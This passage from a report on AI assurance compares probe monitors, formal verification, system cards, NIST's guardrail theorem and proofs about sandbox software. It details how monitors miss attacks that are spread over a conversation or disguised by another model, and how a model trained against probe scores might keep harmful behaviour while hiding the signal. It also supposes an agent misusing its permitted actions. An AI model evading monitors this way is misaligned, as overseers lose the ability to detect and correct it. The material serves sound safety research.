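| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long texts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The linear probe misses nearly every attack in a long text because a short harmful request barely changes the average over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The selected probe instead uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, which largely fixes the problem with long texts but doesn't fix the one with disguised attacks. Alfano and colleagues saw a similar gap between artificial and real data. At the strict setting, their probe caught 92.1% of harmful sessions from simulated attacks but only 72.7% from deployment data.

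Attackers choose their inputs, so a monitor's average detection rate can be misleading. Alfano and colleagues tested a probe on recorded attacks that had beaten Beam's other safeguards. The probe reduced the share of all attempts that succeeded undetected from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one successful attack still went undetected for 16 of the 88 prohibited goals. These attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe. Kramár and colleagues say that their own methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who do adapt.

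Persistence helps attackers here too, since a monitor with an independent 99% chance of catching each attempt will probably miss at least one of 100. An operator can suspend accounts that trigger repeated alarms, which makes persistence riskier but doesn't stop someone with many accounts.

A model might also learn to evade a probe, because training directly changes the activations that the probe reads. If developers reward a model for low probe scores, it may keep the harmful behaviour and lose only the signal that the probe detects. Anthropic argues that internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's output, which is plausible when the attacker is a user who can change only the prompt. Alfano and colleagues are interested in using probe scores in training, but leave open whether a probe would still work on a model that tries to evade it.

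## What assurance do deployed systems get in practice?

Standards recommend formal proofs for some small control networks, but there seems to be no public case of an authority certifying a neural network based on one. Developers release language models based on tests and monitoring, without proof of how the models will behave. Proofs are more useful for the ordinary software around a model, and in 2026 AI made those proofs much easier to produce.

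### Small networks in vehicles, plants and accelerators

*Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, lists three documents on machine learning in safety-critical systems: ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469. All three recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. But IEC 61511, the safety standard for industries such as chemicals, doesn't consider neural networks for the equipment that shuts down a dangerous process.

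The newer standards also describe how to develop a specification. For a cooling system, a safety engineer might start from a risk analysis and require that the water never overheat. A control engineer turns this into a limit, such as 60°C, and a formal methods expert translates it into a form the verifier accepts. Fink and colleagues warn that people from these fields often misunderstand each other, so the process can take several rounds.

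Researchers at CERN have verified some properties of a neural network that controls a cooling tower. To find out whether the network could ever choose a fan speed within a certain range, they gave the verifier the claim that it never does. A counterexample to that claim would be an input that produces a speed in the range. Other CERN groups have taken first steps towards verifying a network for radiation monitors, and are studying the robustness of one that will help align parts of the Large Hadron Collider. None of this research amounts to certification.

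The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. Under this guidance, an applicant should define the network's operating conditions and show that the trained network is stable and robust under them. A formal proof is one way to show this. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on more detailed rules. The closest thing to a certification case is a 2023 research study by EASA and Collins Aerospace, which examined how formal methods could support approval of a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component.

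Aviation authorities accept proofs about ordinary software. A 2011 supplement to the industry's software standard lets manufacturers replace some tests with proofs, and Airbus had already done this for parts of the A380's software. So the main obstacle is probably not that regulators distrust proofs.

The academic literature also contains little evidence from real use. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and found persistent problems with scaling to large models and with real-world validation. The review covered only published research, so it would have missed manufacturers' confidential certification files.

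### What supports the release of a language model

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, protect them from intruders and report serious incidents. It doesn't require a proof of how the models behave.

Developers usually publish their test results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, covers how often the model refused harmful requests, how it behaved in staged situations that tempted it to deceive people, and how much it helped people plan a biological attack. It also covers red teaming by people inside and outside the company, but it contains no formal proof about the model's behaviour.

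A refusal rate in a system card usually provides weaker assurance than a statistical certificate, even with error bars, because developers tend to write or select the test prompts instead of drawing them at random from real traffic.

A developer can also act without a guarantee, as Anthropic did when it released Opus 4. Its policy called for stricter safeguards if a model could substantially help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out, so it applied the safeguards.

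After release, operators rely on monitors such as the probes described earlier, and on incident response. When they discover a new kind of misuse, they can suspend accounts, update filters or withdraw the model, which limits the damage from later attempts but not from the first.

### Does NIST's theorem support constant updating?

In June 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt (one written to get around a model's rules). The agency cited the proof as a reason to constantly monitor and update AI systems. That advice is sensible, but the theorem supports neither it nor the announced conclusion about guardrails.

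Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, gives the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) by adapting Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A journal version of the paper appeared in May 2026.

The theorem concerns a policy that blocks certain prompts and a checker, $C$, that examines proofs. $C(T, p)$ equals 1 if the statement $T$ is true and $p$ is a valid proof of it. Vassilev assumes that prompts can have any length, that computing power is unlimited, and that the policy blocks infinitely many prompts. The last assumption is mild, because adding harmless text to a blocked prompt produces a longer one that the policy should also block. The theorem is then that for every checker $C$ there is a true statement $T$ with

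$$C(T, p) \ne 1 \quad \text{for every } p.$$

In other words, some true statement has no proof that the checker accepts. In Vassilev's proof, the statement is "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits", where $x$ is a blocked prompt. This must be true of some blocked prompts, because only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt.

Such a statement has no proof when $n$ is large. Suppose the checker accepted a proof for some prompt with $n$ equal to a million. A program could then search through all pairs of blocked prompts and possible proofs until it found one that the checker accepts for this $n$, and output the prompt. Writing the number one million takes 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 50,000 bits, a program of 50,020 bits outputs a prompt that supposedly requires a program of more than a million bits. This is a contradiction,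 so the checker cannot have accepted the proof.

The argument works, but it concerns how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would stop it. Every prompt in the argument comes from the set that the policy already blocks.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the theorem. A policy that blocks every prompt would be useless, but it meets all the theorem's assumptions and no prompt evades it. Another counterexample is a filter that blocks every message containing the word "bomb". A few lines of code can check whether any given message contains the word, even though no checker can prove that some of those messages are hard to compress.

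Vassilev also gives a version of the theorem for real systems, which limit prompt length, but its proof has an additional gap. If programs of $n$ bits or fewer can output every blocked prompt, the statement about $x$ is false for every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker accepts no proof of the statement. But the theorem requires a true statement that has no proof, and a checker is supposed to reject proofs of false statements.

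The paper gives better reasons to expect guardrails to fail. One is that language is ambiguous. In Vassilev's example, a request to show how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief. As with the question about paracetamol, a filter that has only the text can't tell them apart. Vassilev also cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. That result is good evidence about the systems tested, and it doesn't depend on the theorem about compression.

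NIST advises red teams to constantly look for new attacks, developers to update the guardrails against each one, and operators to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. Vassilev wants new attacks to take too much time and money to find. A developer could test whether updates achieve this by measuring how many hours a red team needs to find the next successful attack, and whether that number rises after each update. The theorem doesn't help with this because it doesn't address how much time or money it takes to find an attack. Even if it proved that every fixed set of guardrails fails, that would apply to the updated set as much as to the old one.

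### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Operators can limit the damage from a successful attack by securing the software around the model. Proving properties of that software has recently become much more practical. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Proofs like these used to take experts years.

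The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the team turned existing tests into statements about all inputs under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The statements require the program to exit normally on every one of them, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code).

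Claude wrote proofs of 239 such statements, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks and produced about 180 million lines of proof. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or roughly 33 per instruction.

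Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Where a library needed a fix, the proof covers only the fixed version, so the guarantee doesn't apply to users until they install it.

The guarantee has several other limits:

- It applies to programs compiled for RISC-V processors, while most computers and phones use other kinds.
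- Each program runs in a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, and all its code is in one file. OpenNET notes that problems with multithreading, dynamic linking and faulty hardware remain possible.
- It covers the 239 tested entry points, not every function in the libraries.
- A program can pass without being correct. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy the specification.

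In some cases Claude proved more than the absence of crashes. It proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The team then ran 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard version of Python. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences, about 850, were all in known edge cases. Such tests are useful even after a proof because they can expose mistakes in the formal description.

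In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that people should name the properties that have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Verifying compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, but people must still trust the models of the processor and of Linux, the definitions, and the proof checker. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the software on which the verified program ran.

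Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a process in which AI agents write the proofs, deterministic tools check them, and people focus on reviewing the main properties and the formal versions of the cryptographic standards. SymCrypt is part of Windows, so these proofs concern code in everyday use.

### Why learned weights are different

Suppose a program rejects any message longer than 1,000 bytes and copies every other message into a 1,000-byte buffer. A proof that it never writes outside the buffer needs only the fact that whenever the program copies a byte, that byte's position is within the message and the message is at most 1,000 bytes long. The same short argument covers every possible message. Finding the right fact can take skill, but the programmer added the length check for a reason, which an AI can work out from the code. If the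 AI guesses wrong, the proof checker rejects the attempt and the AI can try again.

A language model has no comparable line of code that stops it from giving dangerous advice. Training spreads the tendency to avoid such advice over billions of weights, and there may be no short argument that it holds for every prompt. If no such argument exists, an AI can't find one, even though vibecheck's developers showed that an AI can write a better verifier.

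A language model is also harder to repair than an ordinary program. If a program lacks a length check, Claude can add one and finish the proof. Developers can retrain a language model that gives a dangerous answer to one prompt, but retraining also changes its behaviour on other prompts, and a proof about the old weights no longer applies. Developers still lack a precise specification of harmlessness.

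The program that runs a language model is ordinary code, and Claude could probably prove that a simple version of it never reads outside the memory that holds the weights. Because the program treats the weights as data, the same proof would hold for any weights of the right size, including those of a model trained to write malware.

### Proofs that hold whatever the model does

An operator needs a proof about the software that limits a model's actions to hold regardless of the model's weights. Suppose an AI agent may read files in a folder called "project" and nowhere else. The agent can't open files itself, so it sends each request to a small program that opens the file only if the rule allows it. Engineers can try to prove that the program never opens a file outside the folder, whatever the request. Such a proof would cover requests from a well-behaved model, a confused one or one that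 an attacker has taken over.

Trying to prove this can also expose mistakes in the program. A careless version might check only that the requested path begins with "project/". The path "project/../passwords" passes that check but leads out of the folder, because two dots mean "go up one level". The proof would fail because of such paths, and the engineers could change the program to work out the file's real location first. Checking a path this way usually takes far less time than a forward pass.

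Small controllers can have the same protection. One of the categories in Newcomb and Ochoa's review is shielding, in which a separate component prevents a network from taking unsafe actions. If a fan must run at between 20% and 80% of its top speed and the network asks for $u$, the shield can send

$$\min(\max(u,\, 20),\, 80)$$

to the motor. The result always lies in the permitted range, however the network behaves. Showing that the water stays below 60°C is much harder, because it also requires a model of the cooling system.

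Programs that check a model's output work well when a correct answer is easy to recognise. A model that schedules trains may be impossible to understand, but a short program can confirm that the model's timetable never puts two trains on the same stretch of track at once. Engineers can then prove that this program never overlooks a conflict. Similarly, the proof assistant Rocq checks proofs that Claude writes.

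Such rules can't prevent harm that an agent does with its permitted actions. An agent allowed to edit the project folder can ruin the project, and one allowed to email a colleague can send that colleague false information. Tighter rules prevent more harm but also block more of the agent's work. A real sandbox is also more complex than the file example. It usually has to handle many threads at once, which Claude's 239 proofs did not cover.

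The table compares the main methods by the extra work they require for each request once a system is in use.

| Method | Cost per request | What it guarantees | Where it is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about a whole region of inputs | None after the initial proof | The property holds for every input in the region, usually in exact arithmetic | Small controllers, mostly in research |
| Proof of local robustness | Roughly 1,000 to 150,000 forward passes on small networks | No small change to this input alters the answer | Research benchmarks |
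| Proof of inference | About 1,000 times the original computation, or more | The committed model produced this answer | Prototypes |
| Replaying a sample of answers | One extra pass for each answer in the sample | No certainty about any one answer, but strong evidence if the service is consistently wrong | Tests of services that run open models |
| Statistical certificate for a model | None after the tests | A bound on the failure rate for requests drawn the same way, with a stated confidence | Evaluation before release |
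| Randomized smoothing | Hundreds of passes or more | With a stated confidence, no change within a certain distance alters the vote | Research on classifiers |
| Conformal prediction | One ordinary pass and a comparison with a threshold | The set contains the right answer at a stated average rate | Tasks with a fixed list of answers |
| Red teaming | None | Nothing, but it finds failures that developers can fix | Release of language models |
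| Probe followed by a second check | About 1% more computation in the best systems | Nothing about any single answer | Live language-model traffic |
| Proof about the surrounding software | Usually far less than a forward pass | The software follows its rule whatever the model outputs, as long as the proof's assumptions hold | Cryptography and open-source libraries, with AI sandboxes a natural next step |
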